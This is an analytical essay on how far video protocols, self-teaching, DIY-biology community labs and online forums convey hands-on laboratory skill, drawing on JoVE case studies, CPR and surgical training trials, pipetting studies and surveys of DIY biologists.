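A video shows the order and pace of the steps, how the experimenter sits and holds her tools, and where the equipment stands. It can also show what a good result looks like, which beginners badly need to know and which is hard to put into words. Rock-Torcivia (2026), in *Methods videos reduce research variability, improve reproducibility*, quotes a JoVE editor on the angle of a pair of forceps, and a veterinary reviewer on the layout of equipment and the timing of anaesthesia. Written methods often leave all of these out.

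A camera can also catch details that no one thought to mention, like the frame of Collins's laser, but editing reduces this advantage. Whoever chooses ten minutes out of several hours will naturally keep the parts that seem important, so a detail that nobody knows is important will be kept only by chance.

Some evidence suggests that films answer viewers' questions. A laboratory at Cornell University published a text protocol for imaging chick embryos, but other researchers kept having trouble with it. JoVE's *Video Effectiveness in Research* (2021) reports that enquiries fell sharply after the laboratory also published a film. Enquiries might have fallen anyway as the technique got older, but viewers who could see the answer would have had less reason to ask.

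Force is harder to record. The JoVE editor also mentions that text fails to convey the pressure on a scalpel, but a film shows only what that pressure does to the tissue, so the viewer has to guess how hard to press. *Restricted science* (Ben Ouagrham-Gormley and Fye, 2014) gives an example from the J. Craig Venter Institute, where scientists were moving very long pieces of DNA from one bacterium to another. The DNA breaks unless it is handled gently. One researcher worked beside the team's expert, at the same bench and with the same ingredients, and believed he was copying her exactly, but he got 20 successful colonies to her 2,000.

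If a trained scientist sitting next to the expert could not see the difference, he probably would not have seen it on video either. But the less skilled researcher, though a hundred times worse, still had some success, so a crude copy of an expert's movements may be enough when only a few successes are needed. This example comes from a single interview.

An experiment can also fail because of its materials. Scientists at the company Genentech had worked in Bissell's laboratory and knew one of its techniques very well, but when they used it at their own site, their cells grew into the wrong shapes. The two groups exchanged cells and the gels that the cells grow in, and traced the problem to the cells, which Genentech had bought from an outside supplier. Watching the technique again would not have helped, because the scientists were already doing it correctly.

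A finished film also tends to leave out failure. The Venter Institute's team failed at the DNA transfer for two years, and the scientist in charge of it nearly gave up, but their published article covers this in two sentences. A viewer who sees only a successful run cannot learn what the common failures look like or how many to expect. The troubleshooting lists in *Nature Protocols* and the comments on protocols.io convey this better than film, if their writers are frank.

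Above all, a film cannot correct the person watching it. One psychology project got around this by having learners film themselves. *Raising the value of research studies in psychological science* describes how each experimenter recorded a practice session for the project's leaders, who checked it against a list and told anyone who had made mistakes to keep training and send another. The experimenters only had to follow a script, which is easier to check from a recording than a delicate movement. The method also still needs an expert to review the recordings, so it allows personal training at a distance but does not replace it.

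Jessop-Fabre and Sonnenschein, researchers at the Technical University of Denmark, suggest in *Improving Reproducibility in Synthetic Biology* (2019) that video can capture "some of the tacit information" in an experiment. In Collins's terms, video can supply a good deal of relational tacit knowledge and the visible part of somatic skill.

### Did video protocols raise success rates?

Most of the figures come from JoVE, which sells the videos. Its most impressive case (JoVE, 2018) is a laboratory at Michigan State University where students had to learn to implant a catheter in a laboratory animal's artery. Students typically needed eight attempts to meet a time limit of 20 to 30 minutes, and the success rate was often below 40%. After the laboratory published its technique in JoVE and began teaching with the video, its head reported success rates of 90 to 100%, usually at the first attempt.

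The students already had better help than most people get. Their teacher had demonstrated the procedure in person and made her own video, which they watched repeatedly and which helped somewhat. If the figures are right, a well-edited film added a great deal to an expert's live demonstration. That is plausible because a film can show close-ups and students can rewatch it.

However, there was no comparison group. The students learned in classes with an instructor, and the teaching may have improved in other ways between the two periods. JoVE doesn't report how many students each percentage is based on, and the figures come from a scientist who helped make the film.

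Rock-Torcivia also overstates the original claim, writing that the videos cut the number of tries before a student's *first* successful implant from eight to one. In the original account, students needed eight tries to meet the time limit. With a 40% chance of success at each try, a student would need 2.5 tries on average to succeed for the first time, and with a 90% chance, 1.1 tries. That would still be a useful improvement, but much smaller than a drop from eight to one.

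JoVE's other cases are weaker:

- A scientist at Purdue University said that a film let her learn a brain dissection in two weeks instead of two months. Pritsker's essay credits the film with saving two months of work, though the difference is about six weeks.
- A laboratory at Stanford University estimated that it had saved six months by learning an injection technique from a film. It also had help from a collaborator inside the university. JoVE's 2026 brochure repeats the six months but leaves out the collaborator.
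- The head of a fruit-fly laboratory at the University of Edinburgh said that videos had cut the training time for a protocol by as much as half.

These are experienced scientists' guesses about what would have happened without the film. They have some value because people who run laboratories know roughly how long training takes. But a publisher looking for success stories will not seek out laboratories where the film made no difference.

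Researchers outside JoVE have studied its teaching videos. JoVE (2021) summarises a University of California, Los Angeles study in which students in a chemistry lecture course watched the videos. Their test scores rose, and 96% said they understood the concepts better. The study did not test laboratory skills. JoVE's *Video Effectiveness in Education* (2021) also cites a 2020 study that reported better student performance in biology laboratory courses. Those students also had instructors, so even a large gain would not show what someone could learn from the videos alone.

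The closest thing to an independent test of video protocols in research is *Breaking the reproducibility barrier with standardized protocols for plant–microbiome research* (Novak, Andeer and colleagues, 2025). Five laboratories in the United States, Germany and Australia grew a small grass in sealed containers with a known mixture of harmless soil bacteria, all following the same written protocol on protocols.io, with annotated videos embedded in it. They saw the same main effects on the plants and the bacteria. Only two of 210 contamination checks were positive, and one of those came from a dish with a cracked lid.

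This is a good result for work that often goes wrong. But no laboratory worked from the text alone, so we cannot tell what the videos contributed. The organisers also supplied nearly all the materials, including the containers, seeds and bacteria, and one laboratory did all the genetic and chemical analysis, so the instructions alone may not explain the matching results. The participants were professional plant scientists, and one of the five laboratories was the organisers' own. The study does show that skilled teams on three continents can get matching results when both the instructions and the materials are standard. Some differences remained, and Novak and colleagues attributed the variation in plant growth mainly to light and temperature in each laboratory's growth chamber.

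Nobody appears to have published a controlled trial of the main claim for video protocols in the 20 years since JoVE started. This is surprising, because such a trial would not be especially hard to run. It would give some laboratories a film with the written protocol and similar laboratories the written protocol alone, then compare how many got the technique to work and how long they took. Until someone runs one, it is reasonable to think that good films save trained people some time, but any figure for the saving is a guess.

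### Who was watching?

Nearly all the known users were scientists or science students. In 2015 JoVE had about 500,000 visitors a month, about 80% of them from academic institutions. Teytelman and colleagues said in 2016 that academic scientists were responsible for most of the growth of protocols.io. In JoVE's case studies, every user worked or studied in a laboratory that already had the equipment, the materials and colleagues to ask.

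The remaining 20% of JoVE's visitors would have been about 100,000 people a month. Many were probably company researchers, hospital staff or academics browsing from home, and some may have been amateurs. The total does not show how many tried what they watched. Records for protocols.io are even less informative about outsiders, because anyone could read its public protocols without registering.

A film made for scientists fills only the last gap in their training, so it matters who the users were. The Stanford laboratory needed to see one unfamiliar injection, and its members presumably already knew how to handle the animals and keep equipment sterile. A novice who watches the same ten minutes also lacks those skills and may not realise that the task requires them. Even in Bissell's laboratory, people often needed months to repeat some of the group's own experiments, although they could consult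 the colleagues who had done them first.

We therefore can't generalize from the success stories of research laboratories to beginners, because they could overstate or understate how much a film would help a novice. A clear demonstration of a basic technique might help a novice more than an expert, since the novice has more to learn from it. But the novice is also less able to tell which parts matter, and has no one nearby to point out a mistake.

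## How much manual skill does watching a video teach?

Psychologists and medical teachers have tested what beginners learn from video, mostly with darts, resuscitation manikins and surgical stitches rather than laboratory work. Watching alone seems to increase confidence more than skill, but people who also practise often do about as well as people with an instructor, if they have some way to find out when they are making mistakes.

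### Watching without practising

Kardas and O'Brien (2018), in *Easier Seen Than Done*, asked 500 people how they learn a new skill. About 63% said they first look for someone to watch, and 72% thought watching was the most effective kind of help, ahead of written or spoken instructions.

Six experiments followed, with 2,225 participants in total. Most compared people who watched a few-second clip once with people who watched it 20 times in a row. In the first, 1,003 people rated their chances of successfully pulling a tablecloth out from under a set of dishes on their first attempt, from 1 (none) to 7 (certain). Those who saw a man do it once averaged 3.1, and those who saw it 20 times averaged 3.9. Others read written instructions, and having a minute to read them rather than five seconds made no significant difference to their confidence.

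Nobody in that experiment had to perform the tablecloth trick, but the next three experiments tested performance. In the first, 193 people watched someone hit the bull's-eye on a dartboard, then either predicted their score with a single dart or threw one. In the second, 100 people watched a dancer moonwalk, predicted how strangers would rate their attempt, and then performed it for a camera. In the third, 270 people watched someone trace a maze on a track pad with the controls reversed, predicted their score, and played once.

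| Task (scale) | Predicted, 1 viewing | Predicted, 20 viewings | Actual, 1 viewing | Actual, 20 viewings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Darts (0–100) | 34 | 44 | 27 | 21 |
| Moonwalk (1–10) | 3.2 | 4.5 | 3.6 | 3.3 |
| Maze game (0–100) | 56 | 68 | 48 | 49 |

In each task, people who had watched the video 20 times expected to do better than people who had watched it once, but they didn't perform better. Their lower scores in darts and dancing could easily be due to chance.

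In the last two experiments, Kardas and O'Brien looked for the reason. When 400 people watched the tablecloth clip, repeated viewing made them feel more capable if they could see the performer's movements, but not if the researchers had cropped him out. Then 145 museum visitors watched a bowling-pin juggling video 20 times. Some then held the pins for a minute without juggling, and their rating of how much they had learned fell from 3.1 to 2.2 out of 7. Writing out the steps, or reading the pins' weight and size, had no significant effect. The researchers concluded that viewers learn which steps to take but not how the steps feel, and fail to allow for what they are missing.

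The evidence for this explanation is weaker than that for overconfidence, because the last two experiments measured only what people believed. Holding a heavy pin made the visitors more realistic, but this doesn't show that never having felt the weight would have caused them to fail at juggling.

The experiments also don't show that videos teach nothing, because every participant saw the clip at least once. They show only that 19 more viewings added little, and even that is uncertain, since the maze results are compatible with a gain of up to seven points. Kardas's statement in Chicago Booth's press release, *Easier seen than done*, that people's abilities do not improve after merely watching others goes further than the experiments support. The clips were also very short, and people had one attempt with no practice. Kardas and O'Brien suggest that repeated viewers might learn faster once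 they started practising, but they did not test this.

Other research on learning movements by watching is more encouraging. Kardas and O'Brien accept that watching is better than doing nothing, and they cite evidence that people who watch an action automatically simulate some of what it feels like to perform. This effect depends on having done something similar before and is stronger for simple actions. If so, a trained biologist should learn more than a novice from a film of an unfamiliar technique, because she already knows how most of the movements feel.

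The illusion of skill also makes some of the evidence on teaching videos much less useful. *The role of digital teaching methods in supporting practical skills training*, a review of studies in the health professions, describes a project in which medical students learned stitching and knot-tying from public YouTube videos and practised under supervision. The students became significantly more confident, but some of that increase could come from the same illusion.

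### Watching and practising

The largest trials of video with practice are in basic life support, which means checking a collapsed person, calling for help, compressing the chest, giving breaths and using a defibrillator. It suits such research because the learners are members of the public and sensors in a training manikin can measure what they do.

Bylow, Karlsson and colleagues (2019), in *Self-learning training versus instructor-led training for basic life support*, enrolled 1,301 laypeople. Everyone had a film and a small manikin to practise on, but only half the groups had an instructor. On a test scored from 19 to 70, the median immediately after training was 61 with an instructor and 59 without. Six months later it was 59 for both. Among people who took both tests, the self-taught learners' scores typically did not change, while the instructor-led learners' scores typically fell by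 two points, according to their *Supplementary dataset to self-learning training compared with instructor-led training* (2019).

*Learning Outcome After Different Combinations of Seven Learning Activities* (2020), a further analysis of the same Swedish project, compared 16 kinds of course among 2,529 people. After six months, people who had learned from the film without an instructor averaged 56.8, against 55.9 for the standard course with a film and an instructor, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Four courses that added extras to the standard one, such as web lessons or a device that measured compressions, beat it by a modest margin of about 0.4 to 0.6 standard deviations. Adding web lessons and reflective questions together gave a smaller gain than adding either alone, so some of these differences are probably noise.

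These averages need some caution because about two-thirds of the participants had already had some resuscitation training, though at least five years earlier. Learners can also get a respectable total score while omitting a serious step. Six months after the standard course, nearly half made no attempt to open the victim's airway.

Smaller trials also suggest that people retain self-taught skills reasonably well. In *Self-learning basic life support* (2018), first-year medical students used the same video kit with or without a teacher, and the two groups did about equally well at first. Three months later, the median student made 47% of chest compressions correctly in the self-taught group and 28% in the group with a teacher. A trial among nurses, *Effectiveness of video self-instruction training on cardiopulmonary resuscitation retention of knowledge*, found no significant difference in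 knowledge over six months, but this result doesn't show how well the nurses could perform the procedure.

Instructors made a much larger difference in another trial. Hasselager, Bohnstedt and colleagues (2019) taught 330 laypeople to resuscitate a child and clear a blocked airway (*Improving the cost-effectiveness of laypersons' paediatric basic life support skills training*). Some worked in pairs for 50 minutes, following videos and correcting each other. Others spent two hours in groups of six with an instructor. Of the paired learners, 30% passed both tests, compared with 60% of those with an instructor, and both groups' skills declined over the next three months. The pairs had less than half the training time, so the instructor may not account for the whole gap.

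A weaker teaching method can still produce more skilled people for the same money. From the same trial, Hasselager and colleagues calculated that $10,000 would produce 71 competent people through paired training and 65 through instructors, because pairs cost less to train. Similarly, a free online video might help only a small share of its viewers and still increase the number of people with a skill.

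Learners without an instructor did well in Sweden but much worse here, perhaps partly because of how they found out about their mistakes. The Swedish manikins clicked when a learner pressed in the right place and deeply enough, whereas learners in the pairs relied on a partner as inexperienced as they were.

*A non-inferiority randomised controlled trial comparing self-instruction with instructor-led method in training* (Ko, Yang and colleagues, 2021) provides better evidence for this explanation. Sixty-four non-medical staff at a hospital in Taiwan watched a 27-minute video. Half then practised alone for up to ten minutes with a manikin connected to a screen that showed the depth and speed of their compressions as they worked. The others practised for half an hour with instructors and the screen off. In each group, 30 of 32 people passed.

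The self-taught group did better on some of the skills the manikin could measure, pressing deeper and being more likely to let the chest rise fully between compressions. But only 26% of them checked whether the victim was breathing normally before starting, compared with 97% of the instructor-taught group. The manikin could not detect this omission, and they could still pass because the test required only 60% of the items in each category.

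Teenagers may show a similar pattern. In the meta-analysis *The Effectiveness of Technology-Based Cardiopulmonary Resuscitation Training on the Skills and Knowledge*, technology-based courses improved students' checks for responsiveness when an instructor guided them, but had no clear effect when students worked alone. The difference between the two kinds of course was not statistically significant, so this is only weak support.

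The trials do not consistently favour either self-teaching or instruction. Ko and colleagues cite a review that included nine randomised trials of laypeople's overall performance at the end of a course. Self-taught learners did better in two, learners with instructors did better in three, and there was little difference in the other four. Video did much better in one trial described in *Cardiopulmonary resuscitation (CPR) training strategies in the times of COVID-19*, where 19% of video learners failed to reach competence, against 43% of those who attended a class.

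Most of these learners were only partly self-taught, though, because someone else had chosen a good film for them and supplied a manikin, often one that measured their performance. A person who searches YouTube has to pick out the good advice and find something to practise on.

### Stitches and surgical coaching

Surgery is closer to delicate laboratory work, but the trials are much smaller. In *Basic microsurgical skills can be taught to novices with video material only*, Schildt, Pohjola and colleagues (2025) taught 30 medical students in Helsinki and Prague to stitch a narrow silicone tube under magnification. All had four videos, totalling under 18 minutes, and eight hours of practice. Ten also had hands-on help from neurosurgeons or surgical trainees.

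| | Video only (20 students) | Video and tutor (10 students) |
|---|---|---|
| Median time before training | 53 minutes | 59 minutes |
| Median time after training | 35 minutes | 28 minutes |
| Fall in errors | 46% | 56% |

The students' technique also improved by almost the same amount in both groups. No difference between the groups was statistically significant, and Schildt and colleagues concluded that the two methods seemed equally effective.

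This conclusion is too strong. With ten people in one group, the trial could have missed a substantial difference made by a tutor, and the tutored students improved more in both speed and errors. The trial does show that beginners can make large gains in a fine manual skill with no tutor in the room. Schildt and colleagues also cite a longer course for 77 medical students with similar results.

Video seems to be enough for some simpler procedures. In *Video-based instructions for surgical hand disinfection as a replacement for conventional tuition*, students learned to disinfect their hands for surgery from a two-minute film. In *Effectiveness of Digital Teaching Under Pandemic Conditions for the Donati Suture Technique*, students learned a type of stitch from a video, and the improvement persisted. Schildt and colleagues think that complex tasks still need supervision. That is plausible,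 since there are more ways to go wrong and the consequences may appear only much later. But none of these trials was designed to compare an easy task with a hard one, so we don't know how complex a task can be before video is no longer enough.

The best evidence on expert feedback comes from a different use of video, in which an expert gives trainees feedback on a recording of their own work. *Video Killed the Radio Star* (Anderson, Gillanders and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 15 randomised trials of this method, with 382 surgical trainees and students. In the nine trials whose final scores could be combined, coached trainees scored 0.71 standard deviations higher than the rest. That would put the average coached trainee ahead of roughly three-quarters of the uncoached ones. The advantage over trainees who had received no specific feedback was 1.58 standard deviations.

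But the advantage over trainees who had extra teaching material, such as videos or slides, was not statistically significant. In the largest trial, 71 students stitched artificial skin. Half then spent 20 minutes with a coach, while the other half spent 20 minutes watching recordings of their own performance and an expert's. The coached students improved more, but again the difference was not significant. Perhaps people can correct some of their own mistakes by comparing two recordings, which anyone with a phone could do. In an earlier trial of 29 orthopaedic trainees, however, neither coaching nor watching themselves made any difference.

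*The role of digital teaching methods in supporting practical skills training* also includes a 2024 study of remote coaching. Students watched 80 minutes of video, recorded themselves stitching synthetic skin, and discussed the recording with a surgical trainee over Zoom. They did better when they repeated the task, but the study had no comparison group, and some of the improvement probably came from repetition.

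### What demonstration, practice and feedback each contribute

These results fit a simple account of how people learn a manual skill. A demonstration shows the learner what the action looks like. Practice adds the physical feel that a video leaves out, such as how much force it takes to compress a chest. Feedback shows them where their attempt differs from the demonstration, and without it they may keep practising a mistake.

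Online video provides demonstrations but not practice, and it helps with feedback only if learners can see how their own work differs from the work on the screen.

Learners can get some feedback without a teacher. A dart thrower can see where the dart landed, but not what was wrong with the throw. Instruments can be better than people at some kinds of feedback. Ko and colleagues cite research in which instructors rated 55% of chest compressions with inadequate depth as adequate. An observer is more useful than an instrument for noticing a missing step or a bad habit. What a person can learn alone therefore depends partly on the task, because some mistakes leave no visible trace.

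### An example: learning to use a micropipette

A micropipette is a hand-held tool for measuring very small volumes of liquid, and most biology students learn to use one in their first year. The user sets the volume on a dial, presses a plunger, dips a disposable tip into the liquid and releases the plunger to draw it up. The volumes are in microlitres (millionths of a litre), and ten microlitres is about a fifth of a drop of water.

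A short video can explain how to use a pipette, but it can't give the learner the feel of the plunger, which has two stops. Pressing to the first stop draws up the right amount, and pressing past it draws up too much. Most people would learn the difference with some practice on coloured water, but other mistakes are harder to notice.

| Mistake | Can a learner notice it alone? | What would reveal it? |
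|---|---|---|
| Setting the wrong volume | Yes, by checking the dial | A second look |
| Leaving a droplet on the tip | Yes, if they know to look | A second look |
| Pressing past the first stop | Sometimes, by feel | Weighing the liquid |
| Tilting the pipette too far | Often not | An observer or a recording |
| Releasing the plunger unevenly | Often not | An observer, or repeated weighing |
| Using a pipette that is out of adjustment | No | Weighing the liquid |

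Tilting a pipette changes the pressure inside the tip and therefore the amount of liquid drawn up, as Scientist Live explains. MLO's *The argument for pipetting technique training* adds that some laboratory staff do not know that such small changes in technique affect the volume.

Learners can check their pipetting by weighing the water they dispense, because a microlitre of water weighs about a milligram. A 5% error in ten microlitres is half a milligram, far too little to see or to register on a kitchen scale. A laboratory balance can detect the error, but it can't show whether the angle, the plunger or the pipette itself caused it. To find the cause, the learner needs help from someone who knows what good technique looks like, or has to compare their own technique carefully with a video.

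Even professionals may pipette less consistently than they expect. In *Estimating the intra- and inter-individual imprecision of manual pipetting* (2017), 20 laboratory workers each dispensed the same volume of water ten times onto a balance. A typical worker's results varied by 5.7% at ten microlitres but only 0.2% at one millilitre. Performance was not significantly linked to years of experience. With 20 people, the study could have missed a moderate link, but experience may also do little to correct errors that nobody measures.

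*The Microfluidic Trainer* suggests that recent practice matters more than earlier experience. Volunteers tried to fill tiny channels with a dark liquid, which let them see at once whether they had succeeded. Those who had used micropipettes more in the previous six months did better, but experience from longer ago did not predict success.

In *A Real-Life Reproducibility Assessment for NMR Metabolomics*, Stavarache, Nicolescu and colleagues (2022) had 19 people, including students, make a total of 4,560 weighed deliveries of liquid. After the team excluded occasional accidents, variation was below 4% for all the researchers and technicians and some of the students. However, the team measured each person's variation from that person's own average, so someone who delivered nine microlitres every time instead of ten would have looked perfect. A learner at home could make the same mistake without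 noticing, because consistent results feel like good technique.

Beginners have trouble with the smallest volumes. *Design and Validation of a Pressure-Driven Liquid Metering System* cites a test of ten novices in which many measurements fell outside the permitted limits, most often for water at 20 microlitres or less. Some procedures tolerate an error of several per cent and others do not, and a novice may not know which kind they are doing.

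The closest thing to a trial of learning to pipette at home comes from Nottingham Trent University. *Evaluating the impact of a laboratory teaching innovation* (Omorotionmwan, Rayment and colleagues, 2026) describes how the university sent kits with micropipettes and other equipment to 466 first-year bioscience students during the pandemic. The students also had online videos and a discussion board. About as many as usual passed a compulsory pipetting test, in which an examiner watched them work.

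Fewer than 20% of the students had watched the first exercise video, on how to use the pipette, so practice with the equipment or other teaching probably contributed more to this success than video did. From the following year, tutors guided students through the exercises before they took the kits home, and test results improved. Students were also returning to the laboratories by then, and there was no comparison group, so it is hard to tell how much the tutors contributed.

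Four students from the first year later described their difficulties to the researchers. One had tried two or three times to grow yeast at home, and it never grew. A failure like that doesn't show which step went wrong. Students could ask about such problems on the discussion board, but they were reluctant to because they were afraid of asking something obvious.

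## How far did DIY-biology groups and online forums spread laboratory skill?

DIY biology is done at home or in shared community laboratories, outside universities, companies and government laboratories. It seemed to offer amateurs equipment to practise on and someone to ask when an experiment fails, neither of which a video can provide. Most of the teaching happens in person, although some security analysts saw the movement as another way the internet was spreading skill. If a community laboratory turns a beginner into a competent experimenter, that is evidence for teaching in person rather than learning online. There is much less evidence about what people learned from the movement's mailing lists and forums.

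### How the movement works

Around 2000, when scientists finished a draft of the human genome, journalists began to predict that hobbyists would soon explore DNA as amateur astronomers explore the sky. In 2005 Rob Carlson, the promoter of synthetic biology who had called the spread of skills inevitable, described in *Wired* how he had built a garage laboratory from equipment he bought online. But Grushkin, Kuiken and Millet (2013) point out in *Seven Myths & Realities about Do-It-Yourself Biology* that Carlson was far from an amateur, since he had worked closely with the first synthetic biologists.

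Many of the people at the DIY-biology movement's first meeting were academics. *About DIYbio.org*, the main organisation's own history, describes about 25 people meeting in a pub in Cambridge, Massachusetts, in May 2008. They included a dozen graduate students, a few Harvard and MIT professors, several software engineers, a journalist, and a teenager. One of the two founders worked for a Harvard bioengineer and the other for iGEM, the student competition in synthetic biology.

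The founders set up an online message board, and small groups met in bars to do simple experiments such as extracting DNA from strawberries. After the 2008 recession, struggling biotech companies sold used equipment cheaply on eBay. Within about two years, members were pooling their money to open community laboratories, first Genspace in Brooklyn and then BioCurious in Sunnyvale, California. These laboratories depend on volunteers, membership fees and paid classes. In 2013, 9 to 12 hours of teaching cost $150 to $300, and membership cost about $85 to $100 a month.

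The anthropologist Michael Scroggins took one of the Genspace classes before spending 24 months at BioCurious. In *This Is a New Thing in the World* (2017), he recalls that his classmates were architects, artists and designers. They extracted their own DNA, practised designing small rings of bacterial DNA, and learned basic sterile technique. Professional scientists had founded Genspace and supervised it closely, and the class followed the same protocols as a university laboratory. He thought it was an extension of the academic laboratory in every way.

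BioCurious was a bolder experiment because none of its founders had worked in an academic laboratory and they designed it for people with no formal training. More than 1,100 people had visited by autumn 2012. But Scroggins concluded that BioCurious had rearranged the hierarchy of experts and amateurs without removing it.

Amateurs had less access to iGEM. In April 2009 the competition stopped accepting teams not based at an institution, citing safety. Students could still use a community laboratory, and in 2011 Genspace provided space, equipment and advice to a team from Cooper Union and Columbia University. iGEM has probably taught laboratory skills to thousands of people, but nearly all were supervised students.

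### Who took part, and what had they done?

Grushkin and colleagues ran the first survey of the DIY-biology movement in early 2013 and received 359 replies, which they estimated at 8 to 12% of everyone involved. The sociologist Anna Verena Eireiner ran another survey in 2021 and received 152 usable replies, as she describes in *Extra-institutional science* (Eireiner, 2025).

| | 2013 survey | 2021 survey |
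|---|---|---|
| Work in a community laboratory | 46% | 53% |
| Work in a hackerspace (a shared workshop, often for electronics) | 35% | – |
| Work at home | 26% | 50% |
| Work in a professional laboratory | 28% | 20% university, 13% company |
| Background in science | 62% studied biology at college or university | 76% hold or are studying for a natural-science degree |

Respondents could name more than one workplace. The doubling of work at home may not be a real trend, since the second survey took place during the pandemic and recruited people differently. The questions about education also differed, so the figures don't show that the movement became more highly trained. But in both surveys, most participants had studied science at university.

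Grushkin and colleagues also asked what experiments people had done in the previous two years. Extracting DNA was the most common. About 45% had added a gene to bacteria, and 13% had synthesised a gene. They wrote that if these people were computer users, few would ever have written a program and fewer than half would have installed one. Only 12 of 210 people had worked with anything that required more than the most basic safety precautions, and most of those 12 had used human cell lines.

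These figures could overstate what amateurs could do, because more than a quarter of respondents did at least some of their work in professional laboratories. They could also understate it, because a third of active participants had joined in the second half of 2012 and had little time to learn. Grushkin co-founded Genspace, and a founder of DIYbio.org helped design the questions, so they had some interest in the movement looking harmless. But they also had an interest in it looking capable, and they reported rather modest skills.

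Roughly three-quarters of respondents to the 2021 survey had worked in academia, the life-sciences industry or a related field. Of all respondents, 57% had worked in academia, in jobs ranging from teaching assistant to postdoctoral researcher. Of the 68 people who had never done so, 43% had worked in the life-sciences industry or a related field. Eireiner therefore thinks it is a mistake to call the movement amateur science. In her view, the "DIY" refers to making do with few resources.

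She may have missed some real amateurs. People who see themselves as DIY biologists and belong to DIY-biology email lists are more likely to answer such a survey than someone who follows YouTube videos alone in a kitchen. Her interviews have the same weakness, as she acknowledges, because she found many interviewees at networking events.

Even so, the movement was small compared with ordinary scientific training. *About DIYbio.org* quotes an estimate by the biologist Roger Brent that about 300 people had manipulated DNA by 1975, and more than 350,000 by 2010. Grushkin and colleagues put the whole DIY movement at 3,000 to 4,000 people in 2013, about 1% of Brent's 2010 figure. If these rough numbers are close to right, universities and companies did far more than DIY biology to spread the skill.

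### What did their projects achieve?

A person who says they have added a gene to bacteria may have followed a kit in a class, so longer projects are a better test of skill. Among these, amateurs have done best at building equipment. A professional PCR machine cost more than $2,000 in 2013, and members of the movement designed a kit version, OpenPCR, that cost $600. About 40% of the people in Grushkin's survey had built some of their own equipment. Many of them were applying electronics skills they already had.

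Jefferson and colleagues report that a Manchester group compared its home-made PCR machine with OpenPCR and a university's commercial machine. The group struggled with small volumes, and the hardest part was getting the samples into a gel with a micropipette. The more experienced members said it had taken them weeks to learn the proper technique. A few weeks is not very long, which suggests that a determined beginner can learn this particular skill if they have the equipment and other people to learn with. The case is usually cited, however, as evidence that tacit knowledge keeps amateurs out.

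The movement's most famous project was a plant that would glow in the dark. It began at BioCurious, and in 2013 the team raised almost $500,000 in 30 days on Kickstarter, promising seeds to more than 6,000 backers. The team consisted of two scientists with PhDs and a business graduate, so amateurs supplied the money while trained scientists took on the biology. In 2017 they gave up without delivering the seeds. The failure shows that trained people with that much money and a supportive community can spend four years on a harmless project and still not finish it, but it doesn't show that amateurs lacked the skill.

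A group in Germany had more success with a less ambitious, self-funded project to grow edible mushrooms sustainably. Eireiner (2025), in *Make your own laboratory*, reports that the group soon had sizeable harvests but then had trouble selling and distributing them. Most of her interviewees had advanced science degrees, so the growers may not have been untrained either. Growing mushrooms also gives unusually clear feedback, because growers can see whether any have grown.

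Home genetic-engineering kits have made some experiments accessible to schoolchildren. The Canadian company Amino Labs sells kits for adding a gene to harmless bacteria so that they glow or smell of bananas. It advertises them as a replacement for the skilled mentor whom DIY biologists used to need. As with other kits, success with these is poor evidence of what a user could do without one. A Canadian member of the DIY-biology community told Eireiner that most people were using very basic kits, and that anyone who wanted to do more advanced work usually had to go through a university or a company.

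Some projects became businesses. Kevin Chen, a co-founder of Montréal's community laboratory, left a master's programme after eight months and started Hyasynth Bio, which aims to make cannabis compounds without the plant. He told a Canadian government meeting that setting up his laboratory had cost $3,000 and that he had raised more than $800,000 over five years. Raising money does not prove laboratory skill, but Chen's case shows that someone who leaves university early can still run a serious project. Many of the others had more training. For *Short on time and big on ideas*, De Lange, Dunn and Peek (2022) interviewed 16 managers and members of 11 community laboratories, about half of those they could identify worldwide. They found people doing technically challenging work, but with access to high-end equipment and professional expertise.

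Lack of skill was only one reason for the modest results. In a thread on the DIYbio mailing list (May 2026), one member recalled trying to make very cheap enzymes for other DIY biologists. Enzymes are hard to keep without a freezer that reaches −80°C, and he eventually packed up his laboratory and went back to academia. Another member wrote that the expense of tools, ingredients and space "bleeds you dry" over time. Both apparently had the skill but ran out of money or time, so it is risky to infer a shortage of know-how from the shortage of impressive projects. A group with more money might have got further with the same skills.

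### Learning from someone in the room

Eireiner interviewed 23 DIY biologists in Canada, Britain and Germany between 2020 and 2022. Community laboratory organisers in all three countries told her that teaching beginners is slow and takes a great deal of individual attention. A British organiser explained that students in universities and companies learn laboratory work almost as apprentices, by shadowing people all day as part of a full-time job. Volunteers with other jobs can't offer that, so community laboratories mostly run workshops for several people at once. The same organiser pointed out that the movement wants to be independent of institutions but still needs people trained in them to teach.

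A German organiser said that you can't just let people into a laboratory and tell them to go ahead, because "there are very few autodidacts out there". The organiser said this despite having every reason to believe that anyone could learn biology, and at a time when newcomers could watch as many laboratory videos as they liked. If videos and online courses had been enough to prepare people for laboratory work, organisers should have noticed newcomers arriving already partly trained. None of those Eireiner quotes describes this, though she does not seem to have asked about it directly.

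The shortage of teachers limits how many people a community laboratory can train. In a hypothetical laboratory, three volunteers each give four hours a week for 50 weeks a year, and a beginner needs 40 hours of individual help before they can work on their own. The volunteers' 600 hours are enough to train 15 beginners a year. Real laboratories face the same constraint. *Enterprise systems thinking applied to community biology labs* says that few people with enough expertise are willing to volunteer, and that community laboratories need experts at every level of their work. A video, by contrast, takes no more of a teacher's time to show to 100,000 people than to 15. How far laboratory skill can spread therefore depends heavily on whether people can learn it from recordings or have to be taught in person.

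### Asking strangers for help

Forums are more interactive than a video but less so than a teacher. Readers can describe their own problem and get an answer that fits it, so forums should work well for sharing relational tacit knowledge, the unwritten details that an expert could supply if asked.

However, the person answering knows only what the person asking has noticed and chosen to mention. In one message that Scroggins reproduces from a BioCurious project on glowing bacteria, the sender reports that "we couldn't detect any bioluminescence". The gene might never have entered the bacteria, it might be there but inactive, or the light might be too faint to see. A colleague at the bench could look at the dishes, check the equipment and watch the next attempt. Someone on a forum has to ask for each of these details, and a beginner may not be able to supply them.

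Nobody appears to have measured how often this works. A researcher could take a few hundred laboratory questions from a forum, count how many got a useful answer, and ask the people who posted them whether the experiment eventually worked. Without such a study, the evidence consists of what users say and what researchers have noticed in passing.

Some of that evidence suggests that forums and DIY groups did help people with laboratory work. Eireiner cites earlier research in which online forums gave DIY biologists technical support and feedback. One of her interviewees did a personal project after hours in the university laboratory where they worked, using online resources and advice from other DIY biologists. But this person was a professional with a full laboratory, who presumably knew how to ask a precise question and act on the answer, and a novice may not be able to do either.

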